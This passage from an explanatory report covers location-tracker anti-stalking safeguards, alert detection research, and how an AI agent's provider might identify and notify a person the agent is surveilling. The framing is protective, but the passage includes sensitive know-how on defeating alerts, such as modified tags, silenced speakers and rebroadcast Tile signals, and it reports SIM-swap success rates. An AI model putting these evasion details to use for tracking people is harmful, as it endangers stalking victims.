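His agent can start reporting her movements at about 9:30 on Monday, as soon as phones in the network pass the tag. The specification sets no deadline for when her phone must warn her, because Apple and Google each decide how much evidence triggers an alert on their phones.

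If she meets him again, the tag must return to near-owner mode within 30 minutes of being back with his phone, and it takes a new address when it does. If they then part, the 30-minute wait starts over before her phone can treat the tag as suspicious.

### What she can do after an alert

A tracker alert is easier to believe than an email from an unfamiliar company, because recipients' own phones display it and they can look for the tag.

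To fill in the details of the alert, the phone sends the network's server the tag's make and model, category and firmware version, but nothing that identifies the individual tag. The server returns a picture, the product name and instructions in her language. It can also send a field that specifies whether the phone should show the alert. Surprisingly, Ledvina and colleagues do not explain when a network may use that field to prevent a warning.

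The stranger can start by making the tag play a sound. Her phone connects to it over Bluetooth and sends a command, which the tag accepts only in separated mode, so that people cannot set off a tag its owner is carrying. The sound lasts 5 to 30 seconds and must reach 60 phon, about the level of ordinary conversation, at a distance of 25 cm. Manufacturers measure this in open space, but a tag under a car seat will be harder to hear. A Czech guide, Centrum.cz's *Někdo vás může sledovat přes AirTag a vy o tom nevíte*, says that Android users can play the sound without the owner receiving a notification.

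Once she has found the tag, she can retrieve its serial number or another unique identifier. Many tags support NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments, so she can read them by holding her phone against them. Others send the identifier over Bluetooth, but only for five minutes after somebody performs a physical action such as holding down a button. Without this restriction, anyone within Bluetooth range could collect permanent identifiers from passers-by. The tag encrypts the identifier, and the phone forwards it to the network's website, which decrypts and displays it.

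The same web page must show part of the owner's contact details, either the last four digits of a telephone number or an email address in a form such as b\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*@i\*\*\*\*\*.com. This is little help in tracing a stranger, but Ledvina and colleagues expect that many victims know the person tracking them, and the ex-partner could compare the digits with a number she already has. Delano and colleagues would reveal no more than two digits, to protect owners who have merely lost their keys. Two digits would leave her less sure of a match, since an unrelated number has a 1 in 100 chance of matching them, compared with 1 in 10,000 for four digits. The partial details don't help her if he registered the tag with a number or email address she has never seen.

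The network holds the full details and should release them in response to a valid police request. It should keep them for at least 25 days after an owner unlinks a tag from an account, and then delete them. The record may therefore no longer exist if someone goes to the police two months after the owner unlinked the tag.

The page displays a message that the owner can write for whoever finds a lost item. A stalker could use it to threaten the person he is tracking, so Delano and colleagues recommend a message that owners cannot edit.

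Finally, she can disable the tag so that its owner receives no further locations. Every tag must have a physical way to do this. On an AirTag, she twists off the metal cover and takes out the battery. In the specification's sample instructions, for a card-shaped tracker called the AirCard, five quick presses of the button stop location sharing and six retrieve the identifier, so a person trying to collect evidence could easily switch it off by mistake. Turning off Bluetooth on her own phone would not stop the tracking, because other people's phones would still report the tag. Centrum.cz advises readers to take screenshots of the alert and the map, and to note the serial number, before removing the battery. The owner can still see the last recorded position and may realise from the lack of updates that she has found the tag.

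If she cannot find the tag, she has few options, because no one can yet disable it remotely. Delano and colleagues want DULT to consider adding remote disabling, but a command that stopped a stalker's tag could also let a thief stop the tag in a stolen suitcase. They suggest that a tag should shut down only if it can confirm that somebody is probably using it for unwanted tracking and that the phone sending the command has already tried other ways of finding it.

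None of these steps would tell the ex-partner that an AI agent has been reading the tag's location. The web page can point her only to the tag's registered owner. Disabling the tag still stops the agent from getting new coordinates, whichever company runs it. Delano and colleagues also propose that finding networks log which account viewed a tag's location and when. If the agent used the owner's login, the log would presumably record its checks as his, and a long series of checks at regular intervals might suggest that software was making them.

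### People without a suitable phone

The specification also requires tags to make a noise on their own, which can alert people who have an old phone, no phone, or a phone on which an abuser has turned off the alerts. Every tag must contain a speaker and use it in separated mode, either periodically or when the tag moves. The specification recommends a motion detector but does not require one.

A tag with a motion detector waits a random 8 to 24 hours after it enters separated mode. It then checks for movement every 10 seconds and plays a sound when it detects any. After that, it checks every half second and plays another sound each time it moves. Once it has played ten sounds or detected movement for 20 seconds, it turns the motion detector off for six hours before the process restarts. The first wait averages 16 hours, so in the tag case the man's agent could report a full day of movements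 before the bag made any noise.

The wait starts again whenever one of the owner's devices connects to the tag, which makes the sound much less useful to somebody who lives with the person tracking her. Suppose a husband hides a tag in his wife's bag and they are apart from 8:30 to 18:00 each working day. The tag spends nine hours in separated mode, and a random wait of 8 to 24 hours has a one in sixteen chance of ending in that time. Even if it does, the tag makes a sound only if she then moves the bag before the nine hours are over.

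Sound is also easy to suppress. In October 2026 the accessory maker ElevationLab withdrew its AirTag Silencer after critics pointed out that it could help stalkers (Mendes, 2026, *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*). Earlier that year Apple had made the speaker in the second-generation AirTag up to 50% louder (BGR, *AirTag Vs. Third-Party Find My Bluetooth Tracker*), but a louder speaker doesn't help if someone disconnects it. Even when the speaker works, a person who has never heard of trackers may not know why their bag is chirping.

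Delano and colleagues want tags to have lights and vibration as well as sound, so that people who are deaf or hard of hearing can find them. Ledvina and colleagues rate a tag with all three signals as "better", but accept one with only a speaker as "good". A light at the bottom of a bag will rarely attract attention, so these additions will probably be more useful to someone who is already searching.

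A person who finds a tag without having received an alert can still learn about it by borrowing a phone. Tapping the phone against a tag that supports NFC opens a web address sent by the tag, and the page shows the tag's identifier and partial owner details. The phone does not need to have detected the tag beforehand. But manufacturers may offer the Bluetooth method instead of NFC, and a person holding an unfamiliar tag may not know which button to press.

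### An unfinished standard

All these safeguards assume that the tag follows the specification, which no law requires manufacturers to adopt. Someone with technical skill could also build a tag that changed its address every few minutes, so that no phone saw one address long enough to raise an alert. Fossaceca and Rescorla would counter this by making the owner's phone register the tag's keys in advance with the finding network's server. The server would sign a limited number of keys for each period, using a *blind signature* that lets it approve a key without seeing it, and would later release locations only for signed keys. A rogue tag could still broadcast any number of keys, but its owner could not retrieve locations reported under the unsigned ones. However, someone who bought ten tags could use ten times as many keys, a problem the draft leaves open.

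That draft has since lapsed. DULT submitted neither the standard nor a description of existing tracker systems by July 2025, the date set in its charter. It had also cancelled a meeting planned for that June, according to an IETF agenda (2025). In April 2026 the IETF listed two of the group's three documents as expired. One was the finding draft, last revised in June 2025. The other was the protocol for the tags themselves, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol* (Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues, 2024), which had never gone beyond its first version. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, so this shows that work had stalled, not that the IETF had rejected the proposals.

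Only the threat model is still being revised. Delano and colleagues updated it in August 2026, but it still cites the same versions of the two expired drafts and refers to a separate document on detection algorithms that the group has yet to produce. Apple and Google renewed their own draft in January and June 2026. The June version expires on 27 December, and the companies have classed it as informational, so it would not become an IETF standard even if the IETF published it.

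Phones already give alerts without a finished standard, so the delay mainly affects the changes requested by victims' advocates and in the threat model. Apple and Google can revise their draft without accepting those changes. The IETF's *DULT WG Accessory Protocol (Document #3)* (2025) records an objection from December 2023 that manufacturers could avoid printing a unique identifier on the tag, although police and prosecutors rely on those identifiers as evidence. The companies' June 2026 draft still requires a printed number only on tags that have a serial number, and lets manufacturers use another means of identification instead.

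## How phones detect a tracker, and how well the alerts work

Apple and Google must decide how much evidence their phones need before displaying a warning. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but gives a stalker more time to track someone undetected.

### From sightings to a warning

A phone can look for trackers in two ways. In a *manual scan*, the user opens an app and asks it to list the tags nearby. Delano and colleagues want every platform to offer this, and to show when the phone encountered each tag over, for instance, the past 12 hours. The list would leave out tags that are close to their owners, to prevent abuse. *Background scanning* runs without any action by the user. It is the only kind likely to help the ex-partner in the tag case, who has no reason to start a scan.

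AirGuard, an app from a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, tries to scan every 15 minutes on Android, but since Android 13 the operating system can extend the interval to an hour to save power. On an iPhone, the operating system scans almost continuously on the app's behalf, but Apple does not let outside apps search for AirTags in the background, so AirGuard's iPhone users have to scan for them manually.

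In *Please Unstalk Me*, Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick (2024) describe AirGuard's rule, which their group adapted from Apple's after reverse-engineering it. By default, the app warns its user if it has seen the same tag at three different places over at least 60 minutes. It treats sightings within a radius of 150 metres as one place, so that a neighbour's tag does not trigger a warning. Users can choose a stricter setting (two places and 30 minutes) or a more relaxed one (five places and 120 minutes).

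Under the default rule, the ex-partner could not get an alert before 10:30 on Monday, an hour after the tag in her bag entered separated mode. If she stays in her office until the evening, the phone has seen the tag at only one place, and the alert may not appear until she has stopped at a shop and gone home. By then the man's agent has her address. (AirTags may give her a slightly earlier start. In measurements by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Snatcher*, they entered separated mode after about 13 minutes on average, well within the 30 minutes that the specification mentions.)

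A fixed rule treats a tag that barely meets the threshold the same as one that has followed someone for a week. Delano and colleagues suggest a *confidence score* that combines several kinds of evidence. The table applies their five factors to the hidden tag and to a set of keys a colleague left in the office.

| Factor | Tag in the ex-partner's bag | Colleague's forgotten keys |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of proximity | Near her all day | Near her during working hours |
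| Movement correlation | Moves from office to shop to home when she does | Stays in the office |
| Persistence | Reappears on other days and in other places | Reappears, always in the same place |
| Hardware identity | A known model of tracker | A known model of tracker |
| Surroundings | Inside her home | Only at work |

The length of time a tag stays nearby and the type of hardware it uses barely help a phone distinguish a tag that is following someone from one that is merely nearby. Movement with the person is a much better signal, so AirGuard requires a tag to be detected in several places as well as over a minimum time. Measuring how long a tag has been present is difficult because its Bluetooth address changes daily, and the phone has to link the new address to the same tag.

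The score would determine the wording of the message. A low score might produce a note that an unfamiliar tag was briefly nearby, while a high score might produce an urgent warning with instructions for disabling the tag. Delano and colleagues do not say how much weight each factor should have.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts if very few of its users are being followed. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of hidden trackers in a given week, and wrongly alerts 1% of the people who have none. If *p* is the proportion of users with a hidden tracker, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alert rate, the proportion of alerted users who really have one is

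*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The figures below are illustrative and assume a million users in each column.

| | General public | General public, better detector | People who have just left an abusive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a hidden tracker | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 50,000 (1 in 20) |
| False-alert rate | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Correctly alerted | 95 | 95 | 47,500 |
| Wrongly alerted | 9,999 | 1,000 | 9,500 |
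| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.9% | 8.7% | 83% |

Even if the detector gave a tenth as many false alerts, more than nine in ten alerts to the general public would still be false. For half to be genuine, it could wrongly alert only about one user in 10,500. Among people who have just left an abusive partner, though, five in six of the original detector's alerts are genuine. A phone maker that sets one threshold for everybody has to set it mainly for people whom nobody is tracking. This is a good argument for letting people adjust the sensitivity, as AirGuard does and Delano and colleagues recommend.

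Heinrich and colleagues collected data from 14,739 AirGuard users over two weeks in November 2023. The app sent 19,584 warnings to 1,986 users, or about ten each. Users tapped on only 799 of the warnings and reported finding 12 hidden trackers, ten in cars and two in backpacks. The true number of hidden trackers could be higher, because only the Android version let users report a find and reporting was optional. Users marked about 1% of the warnings as false alarms, but the researchers think that many more were false and that users ignored them.

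Nearly three-quarters of the warnings were about trackers made by Tile, although AirTags were more widespread. At the time, a Tile tracker kept the same Bluetooth address permanently and did not signal whether its owner was nearby. If a user worked with a Tile owner and later met them at the supermarket, the app counted the tag as having followed the user there. The median Tile warning came more than three days after the app first detected the tag, compared with 70 minutes for Samsung's SmartTags. Tile trackers that triggered warnings triggered an average of 4.7 each. A person who believed the first warning would probably have found the tag before the fifth, so most of these tags probably belonged to relatives and colleagues.

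Flights also cause false alarms. When a passenger turns off Bluetooth, the tag in their luggage behaves as if its owner had gone, and it then travels several hundred miles with everyone else on board.

People who get too many such warnings stop reading them. An Android Authority writer with both iPhones and Android phones at home reports getting alerts about "unknown" trackers almost every day. Delano and colleagues propose letting users *snooze* alerts for a tag they trust, such as the one on a spouse's keys. The alerts would resume after a while in case the trust was misplaced. The phone would need a way to recognise the snoozed tag after its address changed, or the alerts would start again the next day. Some platforms may instead let a family share ownership of a tag, but then an abuser could add his partner as a co-owner so that her phone never warned her about it.

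### What tests of the alerts found

*Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2023) tested five brands of tracker during a game run by the Assassins' Guild, a student society. The players knew they might be tracked and had an incentive to find and remove the tag, but they rarely used the anti-stalking features, which helped little when they did. At the time, many of these features worked only if a person started a scan.

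*I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found in an experiment that an AirTag or a SmartTag could locate half of a person's movements to within 10 metres, with a one-hour delay. Following someone in real time was less practical because getting a position accurate to 100 metres usually took at least 10 minutes. An alert after two hours may therefore stop a stalker from learning where someone is going next, but by then he can already reconstruct much of the first hour.

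Automatic alerts have helped, especially on iPhones. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 people knowingly carried an active AirTag, half of them with iPhones and half with compatible Android phones. All 25 iPhone users received an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android users did. Because the groups were small, the true detection rate on Android could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%, but the gap between the two systems is too large to be explained by chance.

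The conditions were also better than most people would have, because the researchers made sure that every phone had the right settings and that participants kept the tag with them. In an earlier pilot, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (*Will Our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, 2024) found that participants had often switched off a setting the alerts need, and that most did not know they had. Alerts depend on Bluetooth and location services, which people turn off for unrelated reasons such as saving power.

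Most of the alerts arrived after the person had reached home. Apple and Google intend this, because a tag that follows someone home is much less likely to belong to a stranger on the same bus. But a woman who has moved to get away from an ex-partner most needs to keep her new address from him.

In *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues report that a further 19 people carried a disguised AirTag in what they thought was a study of activity tracking. Most received an alert within 24 hours, and many of them disregarded it entirely. The alert said that an AirTag was moving with them and that its owner could see its location, but it did not mention stalking, so someone who had never heard of AirTags had to work out the danger alone. One participant said they would turn off their phone, which would have left the tag working and stopped any further alerts. People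 who knew more about the technology tended to play the tag's sound, look for the tag and then consider disabling it.

When the researchers asked participants to find an AirTag hidden in the boot of a car, many could barely hear it, and some could not tell whether the sound came from the tag or the phone. This matters because 70% of the trackers that AirGuard users reported finding in the year to November 2023 were in or on a car.

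In the most recent comparison, *AirCatch* (2026), Mishra, Noubir and colleagues carried trackers from several brands alongside an iPad and a Google Pixel phone and waited for alerts. When a device could detect a tracker, it took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour. The iPad detected AirTags and trackers for Google's network. The Pixel detected those too, but missed other companies' trackers that use Apple's network. Neither device's built-in detection found Samsung or Tile trackers. The AirGuard app covered more brands and generally warned sooner.

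These results call for some caution because Mishra and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran, and their iPad used iPadOS 16.2, which predates Apple's introduction of the shared alerts. A current iPhone may do better. The Pixel ran Android 16, so old software is a less likely explanation for its gaps, which suggest that the common specification has not yet led to consistent coverage.

Gerhardt and Fassl's experiments predate the second-generation AirTag. The newer tag's speaker is louder and, according to *How to Tell if Someone Else's Apple AirTag Is Tracking You*, harder to remove. That should help people find the tag, but it does not change when their phones alert them.

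Much faster detection is possible in principle. Heinrich and colleagues describe two research apps. One needed 10 minutes and 300 metres of travel to identify a tracker, but it scanned constantly and quickly drained the battery. The other was expected to need only one minute and 200 metres, and it saved power by scanning only when the user started to move. Its developers were still working on false alarms among friends travelling together. Neither team released its app to the public, so nobody knows how many false alarms the apps would cause in daily use.

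### Tile's manual scan and anti-theft mode

Tile, which the family-safety company Life360 owns, made a different choice about whom to protect. In *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol*, Kumar, Raymaker and Specter (2025) reverse-engineered Tile's Android app and monitored the traffic between the app, a Tile Mate tracker and Tile's servers.

They found that Tile's detection feature, Scan and Secure, works only in the Tile app and only when the user starts it from a settings menu. She then has to keep moving for about 10 minutes while the app makes six Bluetooth scans, and the scan stops if she leaves the results screen. The app then lists unknown Tile trackers and the number of scans in which each appeared. A person who doesn't already suspect a Tile tracker would have no reason to run the scan.

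Even a user who scans diligently may be wrongly told that no tracker is nearby. In February 2023 Life360's chief executive, Chris Hulls, complained that anti-stalking features had made trackers less useful against theft, because a thief could scan for a tag and throw it away. Tile soon introduced an *anti-theft mode*, which hides an owner's trackers from Scan and Secure. The app still detects the hidden tracker's signal and sends it to Tile's server, but the server removes the tracker from the results.

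To use the mode, owners must submit a government identity document and a live photograph. They must also agree to let Tile share their information with the police, and accept a $1 million penalty if a court convicts them of using a Tile tracker to follow someone illegally. It is unclear whether Tile could enforce the penalty. Delano and colleagues object that the identity check helps only after the victim has found the tracker, and that the mode makes finding it less likely. They think no mode should turn off unwanted tracking alerts.

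Kumar and colleagues also found that the evidence might be unreliable. Somebody could record the signals of an innocent person's tracker and rebroadcast them, so that Scan and Secure appeared to show that tracker following the user. The company could then identify the wrong owner.

The researchers reported their findings to Life360's chief executive and Tile's support team on 13 November 2024. The company acknowledged the vulnerabilities and discussed them until 4 February 2025, then stopped replying. The researchers gave it 60 days beyond the usual 90 before publishing.

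Tile's design also protected its own customers poorly. The Tile Mate's Bluetooth address never changed, so anyone with a receiver could recognise the same tracker, and probably its owner, months later.

### Letting a tag be recognised only after a while

The other manufacturers do change their tags' addresses. In separated mode they do so once a day, which makes the tags easier to detect but reduces privacy. Ren and colleagues showed that a thief with an ordinary Android phone has plenty of time to home in on a lost item before its address changes. The infrequent change can also expose an owner whose tag enters separated mode while it is still in her pocket.

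In *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* (2024), Eldridge, Beck and colleagues propose a way to reduce this conflict. As Delano and colleagues describe the scheme, the tag could change its address every 60 seconds, even when separated. Its messages would carry small pieces, or *shares*, of an identifier that stays the same for longer. Once a phone has collected enough shares, it can reconstruct the identifier and recognise that one tag sent them all, but fewer shares reveal nothing about the identifier.

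The basic technique, *secret sharing*, uses the fact that it takes three points to fix a quadratic curve. Suppose the tag's identifier is 11 and a phone should need three shares to recover it. The tag picks two random numbers, here 10 and 2, and uses them to build the formula

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 10*x* + 2*x*²,

keeping only the remainder after division by 17. In minute *x* it broadcasts *x* and *f*(*x*).

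| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 6 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 9 |

A passer-by who receives only the shares from minutes 1 and 2 cannot narrow down the identifier at all, because each of the 17 possible values fits exactly one curve through those two points. The ex-partner's phone, which stays near the tag, might miss minute 3 and receive the shares from minutes 1, 2 and 4. It combines them using weights that depend only on which minutes it heard:

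(8/3 × 6) − (2 × 5) + (1/3 × 15) = 16 − 10 + 5 = 11.

Any other three shares would give the same answer, so it doesn't matter if the phone sleeps through some broadcasts.

A real system would use much larger numbers and a higher threshold. Suppose a tag broadcast one share a minute and a receiver needed 30 to recognise it. A stranger who sat near the owner on a bus for 10 minutes could not recognise her tag later, but a tag hidden in someone's bag would become recognisable after half an hour. But a colleague who sat beside the owner all morning would also collect enough shares, and so might someone who pooled data from many receivers before the tag changed its identifier.

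Detection is harder when many tags are nearby. In the example, all the shares were known to come from one tag, but if every tag changes its address each minute, the phone has to work out which shares belong together. Any three shares fit some curve, so the phone needs at least a fourth to check that they came from the same tag. With ten tags in range for four minutes, there are 10,000 ways to pick one share from each minute, and only ten of them use shares from a single tag. Eldridge and colleagues therefore combine secret sharing with error-correcting codes, which can find the points that lie on a common curve without trying every combination. Delano and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how well this works with multiple tags nearby. If the scheme failed on crowded trains, or when a stalker planted several tags at once, it would protect owners at the expense of victims.

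### Partners who live together

None of these methods does much for someone who lives with the person tracking her. Phones ignore a tag in near-owner mode, so hers can detect it only when she goes out without him, and those trips are often too short. For example, if he has hidden a tag in her car, she might drive 15 minutes to a friend's house, stay for half an hour and drive home. Under the specification's preferred rule, the tag spends the first 30 minutes in near-owner mode and the remaining 30 in separated mode. AirGuard's default rule requires 60 minutes, so she gets no alert. But the tag is in separated mode for her last 15 minutes at the friend's house, which is long enough for a passing phone to report the location to him. When she gets home, the tag returns to near-owner mode and changes its Bluetooth address, so her phone cannot easily connect this trip with the next one.

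A longer outing may produce an alert without solving her problem. Delano and colleagues describe a composite case, based on field reports, of a person whose jealous partner always seems to know which friend they have visited. The person eventually gets an alert and suspects the tag is in the car, but can't find it. They can't take the car to a mechanic because the partner controls the family's money and would find out.

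If an abusive man can sign in to his partner's account, he can follow the tag on her own keys and may not need to hide another. Her phone will give no warning because it recognises the tag as hers. Similarly, the wife in the car case gets no alert because the car reports its position to an app that her husband is entitled to use. Delano and colleagues' threat model generally does not apply to connected cars.

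### Trackers built to avoid detection

Phones can also miss tags that someone has modified to break the specification's rules. Mishra and colleagues found that such tags could delay or prevent alerts on every type of detector they tried. These detectors also cannot find satellite trackers that do not use Bluetooth.

Their proposed defence, AirCatch, relies on the radio hardware instead of the address. Every Bluetooth transmitter is slightly off its intended frequency because of small imperfections in its components. This error differs between devices but stays fairly stable for each one, even when the device changes its address. AirCatch measures the error with a pocket-sized receiver that costs about $10.

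For each message, the receiver calculates the average frequency error and four more specific values, which depend on whether the signal is moving from a 0 to a 0, a 0 to a 1, a 1 to a 0 or a 1 to a 1. These extra values help to separate devices with similar average errors. The software divides the messages into two-minute segments, treating each apparent device separately, and groups segments with similar errors. It then calculates a density for each group, roughly

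(number of different addresses ÷ number of segments) ÷ spread of the frequency errors.

Many short-lived addresses with almost the same error produce a high density, which suggests that one transmitter is using all of them. AirCatch raises an alert if the density reaches 1.15 and the pattern lasts at least 40 minutes. The 40-minute minimum is meant to exclude groups of addresses that form briefly as people pass.

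Mishra and colleagues tested the system on two commutes, a car journey, and a visit to an airport, for a total of 457 minutes. It detected the modified trackers on all three journeys, including trackers that transmitted only once a minute, and raised no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that averaged one a day would have about a 73% chance of producing none in 457 minutes. The detection threshold also has to be set within a narrow range. At 1.0 the system raised a false alarm at the airport, and at 1.3 it began to miss trackers in the car. The researchers chose 1.15 based on these same recordings, so it may work less well elsewhere.

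A tracker that deliberately varied its frequency could weaken the method. However, this would require more control over the radio than many commercial tags allow, and it could make the tracker less reliable. The prototype also needs a cable connection to a phone, so for now it is better suited to someone who already suspects a tracker than to someone like the ex-partner, who does not.

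## Finding the right person and getting a message believed

A phone can warn its user about a tracker without knowing her name because it can detect the tracker nearby. In the profile case, the provider has only a name, some facts that the agent collected and whatever the principal typed. From these, somebody has to work out which person to write to, find an address that still belongs to her, and send a message that she won't delete as a scam.

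### Matching a name to a person

Statisticians call the task of finding the right person *record linkage*, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out its standard theory in 1969. For each fact, their method takes the probability that the fact would agree if two records described the same person and divides it by the probability that it would agree by chance if they described different people. This ratio is the fact's weight.

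Suppose the agent's report is about a woman, and 400 adults in her country have her name. The report gives her town, approximate age and occupation, and the provider finds someone with that name who fits the description. The figures below are invented.

| Fact that agrees | Chance if she is the right woman | Chance if she is another namesake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Age, within a few years | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
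| Occupation | 80% | 2% | 40 |

Before any details are compared, the odds that a particular namesake is the right woman are 1 to 399. If only her town and age match, the odds become 90 × 9.5 ÷ 399, or about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. Nearly a third of notices sent on that evidence would go to the wrong woman. If her occupation also matches, the odds rise to about 86 to 1, a probability of 99%.

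That last figure holds only if the facts are independent, and often they aren't. A mother and daughter with the same name may also share a town, a street and an employer, so agreement on those facts does little to tell them apart. The figure also holds only if the report describes one person. If the agent has merged the posts of a teacher in one town with those of a nurse in another, the best match is the namesake who most resembles the mixture, and she may score well.

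### Contact details from the principal

The principal usually knows who the affected person is, so the provider could ask him for her phone number. A recruiter will probably give the right one. But a man who is watching his ex-partner could give the number of his own second phone. He would then receive the notice himself, and the provider would record it as delivered. Texting a confirmation code to the number wouldn't expose him, because a correct reply shows only that the person replying has access to that phone.

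The user could also name someone he wants to frighten and use the provider's notice to do it. The provider can still treat his information as a clue. An address that appears in years of correspondence handled by the agent is harder to fake than one he typed in when asked, but the provider still needs to check it against a source he does not control.

### Collecting data in order to give notice

To tell a woman that someone is collecting information about her, the provider has to collect more information to check that it has found the right person. It may have to look up dozens of other people with her name, who have no dealings with the provider, and then store her home address alongside the fact that a particular customer is watching her. A thief who obtained that file would learn more than the agent's report contained, and so would the customer if the provider disclosed it to him by mistake.

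The EU's GDPR requires controllers to keep no more data than they need, and under Article 11 they don't have to identify people merely to comply with the regulation. But a provider that does run the search obtains data about all the namesakes from other sources, and Article 14 generally requires it to inform people whose data it obtained that way. The provider would probably rely on the exception for disproportionate effort rather than write to 399 women to say it had checked whether they were the person affected.

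A provider can limit the harm done by searching for an affected person. It can search only when the task looks harmful enough to justify it, keep the results away from the principal's account, delete the other candidates' data afterwards, and send nothing if no candidate reaches a set probability of being the right person. But if that threshold is high and the agent knows only a woman's town and age, she would never hear anything unless the provider used a notice that needs no address.

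If the principal has told the agent to read a particular social media account, the provider does not need to search for the account's owner, because the network that hosts it can already reach her. If the network agreed to help, the provider could pass it the notice, and the network would deliver the notice without revealing who she is.

### Addresses that now belong to someone else

Identifying the right person doesn't help if their contact details are out of date. American carriers disconnect about 35 million phone numbers a year and give most of them to new subscribers. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, sampled 259 numbers that Verizon and T-Mobile were offering to new customers. Of these, 171 were still linked to an account at a popular website, and 100 were linked to leaked login credentials.

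Princeton University's page on the study reports that 171 of the sampled phone numbers also produced a hit on BeenVerified or Intelius, two services that sell personal details. (This count matches the earlier 171, apparently by coincidence.) Every number in the sample was available to new customers, so any earlier holder those services listed had already given it up. A provider that bought an outsider's number from such a service could therefore text a stranger. Because the sample contained only available numbers, it does not show how often these services are wrong overall.

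Lee and Narayanan also acquired 200 recycled numbers and monitored them for a week. Nearly 10% received sensitive calls or texts meant for a previous holder. The researchers consider this figure conservative because the monitoring period was so short. Federal rules make carriers wait at least 45 days before reassigning a number, and allow up to 90 days for residential ones, but few customers could have learned this by asking. Thirteen calls to T-Mobile's customer service got seven different answers about the waiting period, and thirteen to Verizon's got eight.

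People who have fled an abusive partner are among those most likely to have changed their number. The researchers describe how a stalker could call his victim's old number, hear that it is out of service, wait for the carrier to release it and take it himself. A notice sent to that number would then reach him. He might not need to wait if he can persuade a carrier to move her number to a new SIM card. *Security policy audits* (2022) summarises related work in which researchers tried this and succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts, including all 30 at the three largest carriers, because the carriers did so little to check who was calling.

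The United States has a partial remedy, the *Reassigned Numbers Database*. The Federal Communications Commission announced it in 2018, mainly to stop automated calls from reaching the wrong people, and it opened in November 2021. A caller pays to submit a number and a date on which the right person is known to have held it. The database returns "yes" if a carrier has permanently disconnected the number since that date, "no" if none has, or "no data".

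This works well for a pharmacy, which knows when its patient last confirmed her number. The provider of an AI agent has no such date for an outsider. If the agent has read an old email in which the outsider gave the principal her number, the provider might use the date of that email. If the provider enters today's date, the answer will be "no" even if she lost the number three years ago. The database also covers only American numbers and does not show who holds them now.

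Email addresses change hands less often, but Lee and Narayanan noted in 2021 that Yahoo and Microsoft reissued the usernames of dormant accounts and Google did not. A more common problem is that several people read the same inbox. In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues asked website operators why they had not fixed a fault. Three replied that they had never heard of it, although someone at their address had opened the report. The researchers blamed large teams and staff turnover. In a household, the person doing the monitoring may also read the affected person's email.

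Old postal addresses cause similar trouble. Stock and colleagues sent 67 letters to addresses on the operators' own websites, and 18 came back because the recipient did not exist there. The researchers knew those letters had failed, but if the new occupant of a flat opens a letter meant for the previous tenant, the sender may never find out.

### How many strangers would learn of it

American subscribers held more than 860 million phone numbers at the end of 2018, so 35 million disconnections a year amount to about 4% of them. If a provider texts 100,000 numbers that were correct exactly a year ago, carriers will have disconnected about 4,000 of them. Some of those will still be in the waiting period, and if carriers reassign the rest promptly, about 3,000 will belong to new people.

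The provider will also have misidentified some of the people it meant to reach. The table combines the two kinds of error.

| Share of people misidentified | Texts meant for the wrong person | Right person, but number reassigned | Strangers informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,997 | 3,097 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,970 | 3,970 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,850 | 7,850 |

With careful matching, outdated phone numbers cause most of the errors. Even if a provider identified everyone correctly, it would still notify 3,000 strangers because of outdated numbers. The 4% rate is an average across all types of phone lines, including business lines, and the rate is probably higher for people in hiding.

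Each of these strangers might learn that a named woman is under surveillance, and might know her. To prevent this, the provider could first send only a short message that omits her name and asks the recipient to get in touch for details. Stock and colleagues tried something similar with a friendly email that described no fault and contained no links. About 13% of operators in one group and 9% in the other asked for the report, slightly more than opened it after any other type of email. But many frauds also begin with a vague message from an unknown company.

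### Checking for a messaging account

A provider that has someone's phone number may want to know which messaging app that person uses. Messaging services face this question whenever a new customer wants to see which friends have already joined. The simplest method is to upload the customer's whole address book, but that gives the company the numbers of many people who never signed up.

Replacing each phone number with a *hash*, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given number, adds little protection. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a company can hash them all and see which one matches.

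*Private contact discovery* aims to reveal only the phone numbers that both sides have. In one version, each side scrambles the numbers with its own secret, and the result is the same whichever side goes first. Suppose a public formula turns the outsider's phone number into 4, the provider's secret is 3, and the messaging service's secret is 5. Both sides do arithmetic by keeping the remainder after division by 23.

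1. The provider computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to the service.
2. The service computes 18⁵, which leaves 3, and returns it.
3. The service also sends its users' values, each already raised to the power 5. A user whose value is 4 appears as 12, and a user whose value is 9 appears as 8.
4. The provider raises these to the power 3. The 12 becomes 3, which matches, and the 8 becomes 6, which does not.

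The provider now knows that the outsider's number belongs to a user. With numbers of realistic size, the service could not work out the outsider's number from 18, and the provider could not recover the rest of the user list. Large services have too many users to send such a list to everyone, so Signal compares numbers inside protected hardware that its own staff are not supposed to be able to inspect.

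Even when a search is private for the person searching, someone can try every number to find out which ones are in the list. In 2025 researchers at the University of Vienna used WhatsApp's contact discovery to confirm about 3.5 billion accounts, because the service did not limit their queries effectively. A stalker could use the same feature to test whether an ex-partner's old number is still active. A match shows only that the number has an account, which may belong to a stranger who now has the number.

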